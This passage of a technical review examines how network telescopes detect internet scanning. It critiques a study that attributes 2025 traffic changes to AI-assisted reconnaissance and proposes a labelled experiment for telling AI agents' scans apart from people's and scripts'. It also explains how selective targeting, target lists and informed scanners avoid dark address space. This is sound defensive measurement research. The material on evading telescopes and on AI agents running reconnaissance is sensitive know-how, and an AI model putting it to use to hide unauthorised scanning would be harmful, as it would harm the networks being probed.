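Finally, the system compares the clusters of two consecutive days. It can't simply compare cluster 10 with cluster 10, because the numbering is arbitrary and many sources are new. It uses optimal transport, which treats clusters as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn yesterday's piles into today's. Let p_i be the share of yesterday's sources in cluster i, q_j the share of today's in cluster j, and x_i and y_j the average profiles of those clusters. The system chooses the amounts γ_ij to move from i to j that minimise

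Σ γ_ij |x_i − y_j|²

while using up every p_i and filling every q_j. The square root of the minimum is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the days. A large distance signals a change in scanning behaviour, and the amounts γ_ij show which clusters it involved.

Kallitsis and colleagues applied this method to data from September 2016, when Merit recorded 49 billion packets from 35 million sources. The system flagged 14 September, when Mirai's infected devices began probing port 2323 as well as port 23 in large numbers. Much of the shift was from clusters that probed only port 23 to clusters that probed both. The system also flagged 24 September, when the telescope began receiving replies to a large scan that used forged source addresses to look for domain name servers.

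The statistical support for these two dates is weaker than it looks. The study flagged days with a p-value below 5%, calculated by comparing each distance with the others from the same month. There were 28 distances, and the three largest have reported p-values of 0, 0.036 and 0.071, which match 0/28, 1/28 and 2/28. A 5% threshold would therefore flag two days in any such month, even a quiet one. The two largest changes of the month did coincide with real events. The first event was a change of tactics by Mirai, which was already spreading and had begun using the extra port on a small scale on 6 September.

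In the 2022 data, 70 of the 200 clusters resembled Mirai in their ports and traffic type. Some lacked Mirai's sequence-number mark, which suggests variants had dropped it. Another 67 clusters, with 76,525 sources, matched no known malware or operator. If AI agents had been scanning fast enough to pass the 50-packet filter, the system might have grouped them, but nothing in the data would have identified them as agents.

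### DarkVec and the shortage of labels

DarkVec, a method from 2021, uses the timing of sources relative to one another. It borrows from software that learns the meanings of words from the words around them. DarkVec treats the sources that contact the same service within a time window like the words in a sentence, and trains a model to predict each source from its neighbours. Training gives each source a list of numbers. Sources that often appear together get similar lists, so members of a coordinated scan should have similar lists too.

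Kallitsis and colleagues measured DarkVec's accuracy at 90% on one day of data from its own telescope, against 98% for their autoencoder. But about 90% of the labelled sources were Mirai-like, so labelling every source Mirai-like would also have scored about 90%. Accuracy on the smaller groups is more informative. DarkVec recognised only 14% of the sources belonging to Stretchoid, a scanning service, while the autoencoder recognised all of them.

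CAIDA then tried DarkVec on UCSD data from August 2016, at the start of the Mirai outbreak, when all infected devices should have behaved alike. DarkVec spread them over all six of its clusters, with 12.1% to 22.5% in each. An even split would put 16.7% in each, so the clusters contained almost no information about which machines had Mirai. A method that can't reliably isolate a botnet whose members all run the same program is unlikely to isolate AI agents with different tools and tasks.

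More recent work has had better results in recognising individual sources. In *Contrastive Learning and Correlation Clustering for Sequences of Network Telescope Data*, Presberger, Männel and colleagues (2026) divided each source's activity in one hour of UCSD traffic into sequences of 128 records. Their model used only destination addresses, ports, protocols and the gaps between packets, not the header fingerprints above. It learned to give sequences from the same source similar representations. For sources absent from training, the average similarity was 0.89 between sequences from the same source and 0.02 between sequences from different sources, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

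Different sources from the same scanning organisation had an average similarity of 0.53, and some looked no more alike than sources from different organisations. Presberger and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that separate organisations use similar tools and strategies. So the pattern of a scan can identify a source without packet headers, but it may reflect the tool more than the operator. The method also needs a fairly busy source, since a random scanner must send about 14 probes a second for 128 of them to reach the UCSD telescope in an hour.

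The labels in these studies come partly from lists of acknowledged scanners, which are organisations that openly say they scan the internet. Koursiounis identified 44 in June 2023 and 40 in February 2024. They made up less than 1% of sources but sent about half of the traffic, so removing them makes the rest much easier to study. The lists go out of date. In 2022 Kallitsis and colleagues found three clusters from Censys and one from another security company, Normshield, at addresses missing from the list they used. The lists also name only the organisation, so they wouldn't show whether it used AI agents to run its scans.

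### What the packets can reveal about an agent

Suppose an AI agent acts only by choosing a tool and its settings, and the tool does the rest. Let A be who or what is directing the scan, C the choice of tool and settings, and X the packets. The mutual information I(A;X) measures how much the packets reduce uncertainty about A, in bits:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X)

Here H(A) is the entropy of A before seeing the packets, and H(A|X) is what remains on average afterwards. If the packets depend on A only through C, the data-processing inequality applies:

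I(A;X) ≤ I(A;C)

Once C is known, X adds nothing about A, so C and X together contain exactly as much information about A as C alone. X alone can't contain more than the two together, so it can't contain more than C. A telescope records only some of the packets, which lowers this limit further.

How much this matters depends on how differently agents and people choose. Suppose half of all scans come from agents, and that agents use a tool's default settings 90% of the time and people 60%. The choice of settings then provides about 0.09 bits of information about who made it, out of a possible 1. Even the best analysis of the packets could only establish that a scan with default settings has a 60% chance of coming from an agent, and a scan with other settings a 20% chance.

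If an agent and a person run the same Nmap command from the same server against the same addresses, the packets give no evidence of which one ran it. Nmap makes some random choices, such as its sequence-number mask, but it makes them the same way for both, so any given set of packets is equally likely from either. The two scans would also often look identical at a silent telescope because, by default, Nmap first checks whether an address is in use and skips the port scan if it gets no reply. The telescope would receive only those initial checks.

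The inequality holds only if C includes everything through which the agent affects the packets, such as the targets, the starting time and the machine it uses. For instance, an agent running without administrator rights can't use Nmap's usual SYN scan. Nmap instead opens ordinary connections through the operating system, so the packets lack Nmap's sequence-number mark. If agents often work in such restricted environments, the missing mark is a clue that an agent ran the scan, but a person's scan from a similar machine would lack it too.

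### Scanning that adapts between probes

An agent that revises its plan as it goes makes a series of choices, C₁, C₂ and so on. The inequality still applies to the whole series, but the limit is less restrictive, because every decision can add information:

I(A; C₁, …, C_n) = I(A; C₁) + I(A; C₂ | C₁) + … + I(A; C_n | C₁, …, C_{n−1})

Two controllers might start with the same Nmap command and then react differently to what they find. After enough steps, their choices could be easy to tell apart even though every packet comes from the same tool.

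Most of these reactions come in the follow-up phase of a scan, which a passive telescope can't record, as Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues point out. The telescope can still record how a scanner reacts to silence. An agent that gets no replies from a block of addresses might give up early, try another port, or return with a different type of probe. It might also switch tools, so that packets from the same source first carry Masscan's marks and then Nmap's. A series of changes like this would be good evidence that something was adjusting the scan, but a person or a script with a list of fallbacks might make the same changes.

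Pauses in a scan could help identify an AI agent, because a model typically takes seconds to choose its next step. An analyst can notice a ten-second pause only if the scan is fast enough that ten seconds without a packet would be unusual. At the UCSD telescope, a random scan has to send about 118 probes a second before the chance of an accidental ten-second gap falls below 5%. A Masscan run at 100,000 probes a second delivers about 250 packets a second there, so a break between two runs would be obvious. An agent that chooses each target itself and sends one probe every five seconds reaches the telescope about once every 33 minutes, so its pauses can't be distinguished from the ordinary gaps between packets.

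Visible pauses between fast runs may come from a model's delays, but also from a scheduled job or a rate limit. Telling these apart would require recordings of known agents, people and scripts using the same tools. Such labeled recordings are hard to get from a passive telescope because it never interacts with the sender. CAIDA notes that, for the same reason, telescopes can rarely establish senders' intentions.

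## The Merit telescope study of AI-assisted traffic

Carbajal and colleagues looked for the effect of AI on scanning by comparing the traffic that reached Merit's telescope in 2021 and 2025. They focused mainly on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power substations and water treatment plants. They analyzed 192 million packets and concluded that broad, opportunistic scanning had given way to "structured, AI-assisted reconnaissance". The traffic did change between the two years, but the measurements provide little evidence that AI caused the change.

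### Samples and measures

The team took samples of two million packets at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC on the 15th of each month, or 48 samples a year. Two million packets reach Merit in less than a minute, so each year's 96 million packets cover only about 40 minutes of traffic.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by the 48 samples | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average packets per second | 37,700 | 43,901 |
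| Distinct sources | 1,263,320 | 560,907 |
| Packets to industrial ports | 782,953 (0.82%) | 1,446,160 (1.51%) |
| Packets from Russia | 27.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Packets from the United States | 18.1 million | 32.1 million |

Carbajal and colleagues counted packets to 17 ports that industrial equipment uses, such as port 502 for the Modbus protocol, and looked up the country of each source. They calculated the entropy of the sources and of the destination ports, and measured the time gaps between consecutive packets. They also measured the numerical distance between probed addresses, which helps distinguish sequential sweeps from random scans. They then simulated an alarm that goes off when traffic exceeds a set volume.

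The share of packets going to industrial ports nearly doubled. Source entropy rose and port entropy fell, which the team interpreted as a wider set of compromised machines concentrating on specific services. In 2025 the time gaps had a peak between 1 and 100 milliseconds, which the team attributed to delays meant to avoid detection. The simulated alarm missed 97.47% of the 2025 traffic.

### The year as a label

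The study has no labels showing which packets AI agents sent. It uses the year instead, with the older data labeled "2021 Baseline" and the newer data "2025 Bot Traffic" in the results tables. But botnets and scanning tools also sent most of the 2021 traffic, and much besides AI changed in four years.

The main evidence that AI was involved comes from outside the telescope. Carbajal and colleagues cite an industry report that bots make up over 51% of web traffic and that AI-driven bots are a growing part of it. That figure concerns visits to working websites, which a telescope doesn't receive. In one passage the team is more cautious, calling the results consistent with "automated and potentially AI assisted scanning tools" and leaving the identification of any AI-driven mechanisms to future work. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, which shares some authors with this study and also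 uses Merit data, lists the lack of labelled data as a limitation of its own method.

The sampling makes the results less certain than the packet count suggests. Packets that arrive in the same minute often belong to the same few large scans, so each year provides closer to 48 observations than 96 million. The rise in industrial traffic, 663,207 packets, equals about a third of the packets in one sample. Carbajal and colleagues describe industrial scanning as concentrated in bursts, so a few busy samples could account for much of the rise. All the samples also start exactly on the hour, when many scheduled jobs begin.

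The packet records described in the study don't include TCP flags, so the analysis can't separate scans from backscatter. Backscatter includes replies from flood victims, which go to whatever port number the attacker forged, often a random one. A fall in backscatter could therefore lower port entropy even if no scanner changed its targets.

### Fewer sources, more evenly used

The number of distinct sources fell by 56% between the two years, which contradicts the idea of a larger swarm. Entropy can still rise because it also depends on how evenly the sources share the traffic. If one source sends half of all packets and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 6.0 bits. With only 100 sources, each sending 1% of the packets, it is 6.6 bits.

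The highest possible entropy fell from 20.3 bits (log₂ 1,263,320) for the 2021 sources to 19.1 bits for the 2025 sources. The measured entropy rose, so the traffic must have become more evenly spread across sources. Packets from Russia fell by 24.5 million, a quarter of a year's sample. If a few machines had sent most of those packets and then stopped scanning, that alone could have raised the entropy.

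### What the millisecond gaps can mean

Carbajal and colleagues describe measuring the gaps between consecutive packets but do not mention grouping the packets by source. If they measured packets from all sources together, a bot that waits 10 milliseconds between probes would not produce a gap of that length, because packets from other sources would arrive in between. At 43,901 packets a second, packets arrive about 23 microseconds apart on average.

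If packets arrive independently at that average rate, the chance that a given gap lasts at least a millisecond is e^−43.9, or less than one in 10^19. Many such gaps would mean that the telescope repeatedly recorded no packets from any source in the time that 44 would normally arrive. The 2025 samples last 2,187 seconds in total, so they can contain at most 2.2 million gaps of a millisecond or more, or 2.3% of all gaps.

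Problems with the recording equipment, like the packet loss at UCSD, could produce such pauses. Ismail and colleagues list traffic spikes among the causes of failed captures at Merit. Real surges and lulls in traffic could also contribute, but they would not easily explain a silence across all sources.

Measuring the gaps separately for each source would not support the pacing explanation either. About one random probe in 9,000 reaches Merit's addresses, so a scanner that waits 10 milliseconds between random probes would reach the telescope about once every 90 seconds, which is longer than a sample. A random scanner would have to send between 90,000 and 9 million probes a second for its packets to arrive 1 to 100 milliseconds apart. A scanner working through addresses in order could produce the same gaps at 10 to 1,000 probes a second while it crosses one of Merit's blocks, but many ordinary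 tools run at that speed. The study's scripts are public, so other researchers could recalculate the gaps by source.

### The 97% evasion rate

Carbajal and colleagues simulated an alarm based on the number of packets in each second. They set the threshold at 57,102 packets, the 2021 average plus three standard deviations, and classed 2025 traffic below it as having evaded detection. The 2025 average was 43,901 packets a second, so most seconds would have fallen below the threshold regardless of what was sending the packets.

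A modest rise in traffic would by itself produce rates close to those reported. The threshold implies a standard deviation of about 6,470 packets a second in 2021. If the 2025 counts followed a bell curve with that spread around their own average, 2.1% of seconds would exceed the threshold, compared with the reported detection rate of 2.53%. This estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about pacing, evasion or AI.

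The team then lowered the threshold to 34,928 to detect 90% of the 2025 traffic, but this also flagged 68.10% of the 2021 traffic. That threshold is below the 2021 average of 37,700, so it would flag more than half of the 2021 traffic if the distribution were roughly symmetrical. The team counted the flagged 2021 traffic as false alarms because it treated that year's traffic as normal. But all the traffic in both years was unsolicited, so the test measures how well volume separates one year's background radiation from another's.

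The result also depends on which minutes the team sampled. Merit received an average of 58,000 packets a second, above the original threshold, during the hour that Degen and colleagues measured on 5 April 2025. The percentages don't apply to an industrial network either. At the 2025 rate per address, a plant with 256 public addresses would receive about 24 unsolicited packets a second, in addition to legitimate traffic, which the simulation leaves out.

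Carbajal and colleagues are right that an alarm based only on total volume is a poor way to notice changes in who is scanning.

### Industrial ports and port 2222

The rise in traffic to industrial ports is the study's most useful finding, but about 51% of the increase came from port 2222, which received over 339,000 more packets in 2025 than in 2021. The study assigns this port to EtherNet/IP, a protocol for factory equipment. According to Griffioen and colleagues, administrators also commonly move SSH from port 22 to port 2222 in the hope of attracting fewer attacks, and scanners increasingly check such alternatives. Without the increase on port 2222, the industrial ports' share of traffic would have risen from 0.82% to 1.15%, a gain of 41% instead of 85%.

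EtherNet/IP normally uses port 2222 over UDP, whereas SSH uses TCP. Carbajal and colleagues recorded the protocol of every packet, so splitting the port 2222 traffic by protocol would be a quick check on whether senders were looking for EtherNet/IP or SSH. The 2021 data have a similar problem, because the busiest "industrial" protocol was SNMP, which ordinary routers and printers also use.

The study also compares the 2025 share with the 0.026% that 17 ports would receive if scanners chose ports at random. The 2021 share was already 31 times that level, so the comparison shows that scanners prefer these ports but does not indicate whether AI was involved. Some of the remaining growth appears to involve industrial equipment, because traffic rose to the ports for S7, a protocol for Siemens controllers, and for ProConOS, software that runs industrial controllers.

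### Trends that began before capable agents

Much of what the study associates with AI began years earlier. Griffioen and colleagues used a roughly /16-sized telescope in the Netherlands to measure TCP scanning from 2015 to 2024, using 29 to 61 days of data from each year. Scanning grew from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 283 million in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. It then stayed almost level until 2022 and reached 345 million in 2024.

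The number of scanning hosts had been falling since 2017, even as traffic grew, so the lower source count at Merit in 2025 continues an existing trend. Scans also became smaller and more numerous. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of scans per month rose from 290,000 to 1.3 million, while packets per day rose by only 23%. Griffioen and colleagues attribute this to operators who split scans across several machines and run them below full speed. These changes could make traffic more even across sources even if no AI were involved.

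Sources also probed a wider range of ports. The share that probed a single port fell from 83% in 2015 to 65% by 2022. Among scans of port 80, the share that also tried port 8080 rose from 18% in 2015 to 87% in 2020. SSH scans showed the same pattern, which fits the growth on port 2222.

The fall in port entropy at Merit between 2021 and 2025 does not necessarily contradict this widening. The five busiest ports in the Dutch data received about 44% of scan packets in 2015, 5% in 2021 and 8% in 2024, so scanning there also became slightly more concentrated after 2021. The Dutch telescope has also blocked Telnet's port 23 since 2016, whereas that port dominates at Merit. A rise in Telnet scanning could therefore lower port entropy at Merit without appearing in the Dutch figures.

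The long record also shows that comparing two years is risky. In more than half of all /16 networks, scanning activity at least doubled or halved from one week to the next. National shares can shift as abruptly. Russia, for example, accounted for more than 80% of Masscan scans in 2018. Interest in a newly disclosed flaw usually faded within weeks, so a sample from the 15th of the month might catch the peak of one surge and miss the next.

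Packets with the marks of four well-known tools fell from over 95% of scan traffic in 2022 to under 40% in 2024. To explain the drop, Griffioen and colleagues point to scanning organisations that stopped using the version of ZMap with a fixed identifier. They also consider it possible that more scanners now build their own tools. AI-written scanners could cause such a drop too, but the researchers don't point to them as the reason.

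Some organisations that openly scan the internet were also expanding their scans quickly. The search service Onyphe went from probing fewer than half of all ports in 2023 to all of them in 2024. Griffioen and colleagues recommend removing such scanners before studying malicious activity. Carbajal and colleagues do not describe doing this, so part of the change they found may come from companies and universities that scan openly.

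### A labelled experiment

A direct test would involve sending scans from known AI agents and known conventional scanners to the same telescope at the same time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, show how to label agent traffic. They recorded 3,114 runs of AI agents on 20 tasks, including simulated attacks, and matched the packets to the agents' session logs by time. Collecting the data cost about $2,200. But they captured the traffic on the agents' own machines, so it includes calls to the model that no telescope would receive. Every run also involved an agent, so the data can't show how agents differ from people or scripts.

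The experiment would need to distinguish the agent's effect on the traffic from its scanning tool's effect. In a log published with *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), an AI system plans to start an attack with "initial network reconnaissance" and then runs an ordinary Nmap command. If all the agents in an experiment used Nmap and all the people used Masscan, a classifier could score perfectly just by recognising Nmap.

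AI agents, people and fixed scripts should therefore all use the same tools, such as ZMap, Masscan, Nmap and a simple program that opens ordinary connections. The organisers would assign machines and source addresses at random, so that the cloud provider or operating system doesn't reveal the type of controller. They should also vary the agents' harness. Some harnesses have a second model check each command before it runs, which, according to *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (2026), adds enough delay to hinder active scanning. A classifier trained with only one such harness might learn that delay instead of a general trait of agents.

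Each controller would do two kinds of run. In the first, every controller executes the same command. The packets should then contain no information about the controller, so if a classifier identifies the controller better than chance, the experiment has a flaw, such as controllers running on different machines. In the second, every controller receives the same goal, such as finding the SSH servers in a given range, and chooses its own tool and settings. A difference in these runs would come from the controllers' choices.

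The targets could be a /16 borrowed from Merit, with a few hundred live decoy machines scattered among the unused addresses. The decoys would give agents something to react to, while the unused addresses would record the rest of the scan. A firewall would keep every scan inside the range. Because nearly all the probes would reach the telescope, even a slow agent would leave usable data. Analysts could then remove unused addresses at random from the recordings to find how small a share of a scan still reveals the controller.

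Each run should go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Li and colleagues did this and masked the addresses, but they split the runs at random within each task, so every task in the test data also appeared in training. A stricter test would train the classifier on three tools and test it on the fourth, holding out each tool in turn. It should also hold out whole models and harnesses in the same way. If accuracy falls to chance on an unfamiliar tool, the classifier has learned to recognize the tools it was trained on.

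The experiment should report separately how many agents the classifier finds and how many conventional scans it mistakes for agents, because overall accuracy would be misleading. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods for detecting malicious runs, and all exceeded 90% accuracy. But 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labeling every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven of the methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

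The number of runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the experiment can establish. Twenty runs for each combination of three controllers and four tools would give 240 runs, 160 of them conventional. Even with no false alarms among the 160, the true rate could be as high as 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 560,907 sources in the 2025 Merit samples would produce over 10,000 false alarms. Getting the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conventional runs, and scripts could carry out most of them.

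Researchers would also want to find the labelled runs among ordinary background radiation. Merit's archive contains hourly captures since October 2005, totalling 474 terabytes compressed. Merit Network (2026) advertises the archive as having no gaps, but Ismail and colleagues found 28,549 hourly files missing by June 2025, about one in six. More than half of those are from 2011 to 2014. Captures from before 2020 almost certainly contain no AI agent traffic, but mixing them with new agent traffic would again make the year a clue to which traffic came from agents. The background should come from the same hours as the labelled scans, even though it may include a few unlabelled agents.

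## How the choice of targets keeps scans out of unused addresses

The organisers of a labelled experiment can make sure that probes reach a telescope because they choose the targets, which in other scans is up to the scanner. A sweep of all of IPv4 reaches every telescope, and the hit-probability formula covers sweeps of a random part of it. A scanner may instead sweep only certain networks, return to hosts that answered an earlier probe, or work from a target list, which is a list of live hosts prepared beforehand. These three methods send little or nothing to dark address space, the unused addresses that a telescope monitors.

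### Sweeps of selected networks

*Scanning the Scanners* used live servers as sensors to measure how common selective scanning is. Richter and Berger took firewall logs from 89,000 servers of a content distribution network (CDN), which keeps copies of websites close to their visitors. The servers had 178,000 addresses in about 1,300 networks, and their firewalls logged packets to ports where no service was running. A source counted as scanning if it reached at least 100 of the addresses with no gap longer than 90 minutes. The logs for November 2018 contained 2.17 million scans by this definition.

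A random scan should hit each /8 block in proportion to the number of CDN addresses there. Richter and Berger therefore calculated the correlation between packets per /8 and CDN addresses per /8 for each partial scan. More than 99% of simulated random scans had a correlation above 0.7, so they classed real scans below that value as localized.

| Targets of the scan | Share of scans | Share of scan packets |
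|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the CDN addresses | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| A random part of IPv4 | 66.1% | 39.3% |
| Localized | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Mainly addresses that domain names point to | 1.9% | 4.1% |

About a third of the localized scans touched ten or fewer of the 2,800 separately routed blocks that contained CDN servers. Some could have been one machine's share of a larger job. But when Richter and Berger merged sources from the same /24, the localized share of packets fell only to 27.9%. This check is incomplete because it wouldn't catch machines that split a job across different networks.

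They also compared the CDN with the UCSD telescope, which then covered most of a /8. A typical address received about 3,100 packets a day in both places, and random or full sweeps of the address space accounted for roughly 90% of that traffic. Among CDN addresses that domain names point to, the busiest 5% each received more than 8,187 packets a day, while the threshold for the busiest 5% at UCSD was 4,552. Localized scans also targeted different ports. Port 8291, which administrators use to manage MikroTik routers, was the second most common port in localized scans but only the 273rd most common at UCSD.

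These figures leave out the narrowest scans, because an attacker who probed a single company would seldom reach the 100 CDN addresses needed to count as a scanner.

The cloud measurements of April 2025 support the same conclusion. Kempen and colleagues compared their 336 silent cloud addresses with the UCSD and SURF telescopes and found 941,000 scanners in total, only 0.60% of which were recorded by all three. That percentage exaggerates how much the sensors differ. The cloud sensors identified only about 18,400 scanners, so the overlap could not have exceeded 2% even if both telescopes had recorded all of them.

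The 6,850 sources that only the cloud sensors identified as scanners, about 37% of the sensors' total, are better evidence. A random scanner fast enough to meet the cloud sensors' threshold would have been obvious at UCSD, so these sources must have concentrated on cloud networks. They also looked for different services. Their most common ports were for encrypted web and mail traffic, while Telnet came 20th.

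Some scanners choose targets by cloud company. A visible group of sources contacted all 263 sensors hosted outside Amazon and none of the 73 that Amazon hosted. Kempen and colleagues also measured how similar the sets of sources were at different sensors, on a scale where 1 means identical. Google's Frankfurt sensors scored 0.49 against Google's Tel Aviv sensors, but only 0.25 against Microsoft's Frankfurt sensors. Cloud companies publish their address ranges, which makes this kind of selection easy.

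Of the roughly 157,000 scanners that SURF's telescope detected, 96,620 were exclusive to it. A scanner choosing addresses at random that met SURF's threshold of 15 addresses would have hit UCSD's telescope about 2,500 times. The exclusive scanners may have skipped UCSD's well-known block or favoured addresses near SURF's, but the overlap figures don't show which.

### Networks with live services

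In *Cloud Watching* (2023), Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues compared Merit's telescope with honeypots at 440 cloud addresses during the first week of July 2021. For each port, they calculated what share of the sources that contacted a cloud honeypot also sent at least one packet to the same port at the telescope.

| Port | Usual service | Cloud sources that also reached the telescope |
|---|---|---|
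| 23 | Telnet | 91% |
| 80 | Web | 73% |
| 443 | Encrypted web | 30% |
| 22 | SSH | 13% |
| 2222 | Alternative port for SSH | 9% |

Among sources that actually attacked SSH on port 22, for instance by trying to log in, only 7.5% also reached the telescope.

The telescope had 475,000 addresses, over a thousand times as many as the cloud honeypots, so scanners that pick addresses at random should have appeared there. Such a scanner would have only a 13% chance of reaching the telescope if it stopped after about 1,260 probes, but a scanner that sends so few would almost never find one of the honeypots. Botnets still scan for Telnet nearly everywhere, so the high overlap on port 23 supports the method.

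Izhikevich and colleagues conclude that scanners avoid telescopes, but part of the gap between the honeypots and the telescope may have another cause. Unlike the telescope, the honeypots answered, so some sources may have contacted them only because a different machine had already found an open port. Those sources would not need to know that the telescope exists. The data also predate capable AI agents, so they describe the habits of ordinary attackers, which agents may or may not copy.

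### Returning to hosts that answered

Scanners routinely follow up when an address answers. In *Spoki*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2021) ran a reactive telescope, which answers probes, in the United States and Europe from April to June 2020. About 30% of sources scanned in two phases, returning with an ordinary connection after the telescope answered. A telescope that never answers would have recorded only the opening packets from these sources. Three quarters of the returns came within one second at the US site and within three seconds at the European one.

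The follow-up connections also differed by region. About 15% of those in Europe went to port 1433, which Hiesgen and colleagues link to a flaw in Siemens industrial software, and 10% went to a management port on home routers popular there. Neither port was prominent at the US site, where about 3% of the connections went to a port on Verizon routers. Even a reactive telescope therefore gives a partial picture from a single location.

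The machine that returns to a live host may not be the one that found it by scanning. In *Revealing Informed Scanners by Colocating Reactive and Passive Telescopes*, Ferrero, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for sources that connect to live hosts without having searched for them. They made a /25 block (128 addresses) answer on every port and surrounded it with about 65,000 silent addresses. A source that already knew which addresses answered would contact only the /25, whereas one that scanned broadly would also reach the silent addresses.

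The experiment ran from mid-March to the end of May 2024, and 706,765 sources contacted the /25. Nearly half were BitTorrent file-sharing clients, which the team excluded. Of the remaining 380,410 sources, 34,470 (9.1%), which the team called informed scanners, never contacted a silent address.

Some sources will contact only one block by chance, or because their provider gives them a new address before they reach another. As a control, Ferrero and colleagues repeated the calculation for the silent /25 blocks nearby. Typically 1–2% of a block's sources contacted no other block, and the highest figure was 4.7%. If chance could produce up to 5%, about 15,500 sources remain above that level, fewer than half of those with the label. The more convincing evidence is that the number of these sources per day fell to around 100, a tenth of its peak, within about six days after the /25 stopped answering.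 The number of broad scanners, which had no reason to react, stayed roughly stable.

The team also tried to match the machines that connected with the machines that had scanned on their behalf. It looked for machines that always connected within an hour after a probe from the same scanner, on ports with so little traffic that coincidence was unlikely. This yielded 192 pairs. In most of them, the connection came within a minute of the probe, and only 10% of the pairs shared a /24.

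An AI agent could easily be the one that connects in such a pair. If a rented server ran ZMap and passed the list of open ports to an agent at another address, a silent telescope would record ZMap's probes but nothing from the agent.

### Target lists from scanning services and public records

A scanner can skip the first phase if someone else sells or publishes the results. Shodan and Censys let customers search their scan results for every server running a given program. The AI-run campaign against PaperCut print-management servers, described in the next section, worked from a target list.

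Izhikevich and colleagues tested whether attackers use the search engines Shodan and Censys. They set up honeypots at Stanford on addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years. They blocked both search engines from eight addresses and let one of them find a single service on each of 18 others. Web servers listed by Censys received four times as much malicious traffic per hour as unlisted ones, and SSH servers listed by Shodan received 2.8 times as much. The exact multiples are uncertain because each combination of search engine and service had only three addresses.

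The experiment included seven more addresses that had previously hosted a web page. The team blocked Shodan and Censys from these too, yet these addresses received 7.3 times as much malicious web traffic as the addresses with no history. This suggests that some attackers use old lists, or that lists keep addresses after the service has gone. A telescope might therefore receive a few list-based probes if its addresses were vacated recently, but it would not if they had been empty for years.

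Scanners can also find targets in public records such as the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into addresses and which anyone can query in bulk. Each CDN server in *Scanning the Scanners* had two neighbouring addresses, only one of which appeared in DNS answers. Random scans hit both equally, but the 1.9% of scans in the bottom row of the first table went overwhelmingly to the published address. That share is probably an underestimate of name-based scanning, since the logs excluded ports 80 and 443, where anyone working through a list of websites would start.

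### IPv6, where every scanner needs a guide

The IPv6 address space is too large to scan at random, so scanners have to guess well or use lists. Guessing works because people assign addresses in predictable ways. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2025) notes that administrators often choose addresses that end in 1, in a port number such as 443, in the machine's IPv4 address or in a word that hexadecimal digits can spell, such as "cafe". Some scanning programs learn such patterns from known addresses and generate new candidates. Others use hitlists, public collections of IPv6 addresses known to respond, or watch Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) announcements, which networks exchange to share which address blocks they can reach.

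A silent IPv6 telescope therefore receives almost no traffic. One early project watched a /48 for 16 months and received 12 packets. Other researchers monitored the same block in 2022 and recorded just over 5,000 packets in six months, fewer than a single IPv4 address now receives in a day.

Egloff and colleagues ran four IPv6 telescopes for eleven months and received 51 million packets. They split one of the blocks into ever smaller pieces and announced an additional piece every two weeks, until there were 17. The number of packets arriving rose by 286%. Silent subnets inside a larger announced block remained practically invisible to scanners. The packet total is a poor measure of how many people were scanning, because ten sources sent 73% of the packets.

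Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (*Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, 2025) added more bait. They chose /48 blocks that had received almost no traffic in a regional internet provider's network and announced each one separately. They then registered domain names that pointed into the blocks, obtained the certificates that encrypted websites use, and got some of the addresses onto a hitlist. Certificates work as bait because public logs record the names in them. The researchers used honeypots to respond to incoming traffic.

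Unsolicited traffic to these blocks rose about a thousandfold, and the project collected more than 600 million packets in ten months. Tanveer and colleagues separated the bait's effect from the general growth of scanning by estimating how much traffic each block would have received without bait, based on the block's history and the busiest block they had left without bait. Over 90% of the scanning traffic consisted of pings, which only test whether an address is in use, even though the sensors also accepted TCP and UDP.

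Results like these describe only the scanners that respond to a particular kind of bait. An IPv4 telescope's chance of receiving a random probe can be calculated from its share of the address space, but nobody knows what share of IPv6 scanners watch certificate logs, so the thousandfold rise can't be used to estimate all IPv6 scanning. Live servers give a better idea of the trend. On the CDN servers that Tanveer and colleagues examined, weekly IPv6 scan traffic grew from 10–60 million packets in early 2022 to about a billion by the end of 2023.

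### Better places for sensors

Renting cloud addresses puts sensors where selective scanners look. Kempen and colleagues identified about 55 scanners per address in the cloud, compared with 0.07 at UCSD's telescope, and their 336 addresses cost about $79 a day. The main drawback is that a few hundred sensors catch very little backscatter, the replies sent by victims of flood attacks. The cloud sensors recorded 109 victims during the study, compared with about 19,500 at SURF's telescope. Cloud addresses also receive traffic meant for previous tenants, which a researcher can mistake for scanning.

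A distributed telescope combines small address blocks in many networks. *Holoscope* (Sordello, Mellia and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform of the same name that runs at ten organisations in Italy, Brazil and the United States. The team compared the busiest senders at each /24, defined as those that sent it at least 500 packets in ten days. Sensors in Turin and Brazil had only 40–46% of these senders in common. A random scanner would have to send about 8.4 billion probes for 500 to reach one /24, and about as many would then reach every other /24. Many of the busy senders must therefore have favoured certain networks or not been scanning at all.

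Combining such sensors makes the statistics harder because, with scattered blocks and selective scanners, each sensor has its own unknown chance of receiving a probe. The total number of probes sent can therefore no longer be estimated from a sensor's share of IPv4. Local peculiarities also matter more. The sensor in Brescia received 18 million packets a day, while the others received between 1.3 and 6.3 million. Sordello and colleagues traced the excess mainly to backscatter and suspect that attackers forge Brescia's addresses because those addresses resemble the range that home networks use internally.

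A little-known location like SURF's doesn't help a telescope detect scans that use target lists, because those lists include only hosts that have answered and so leave out every silent address.

The best place to detect an AI agent aimed at one organisation is probably the unused addresses inside that organisation's own network. Suppose a company uses half of a /24 and an agent tries 20 of its addresses at random. The chance that all 20 are in use is less than one in a million, and the company would have good reason to look into even one probe of an unused address. But an agent that starts from the company's DNS records could miss every unused address.

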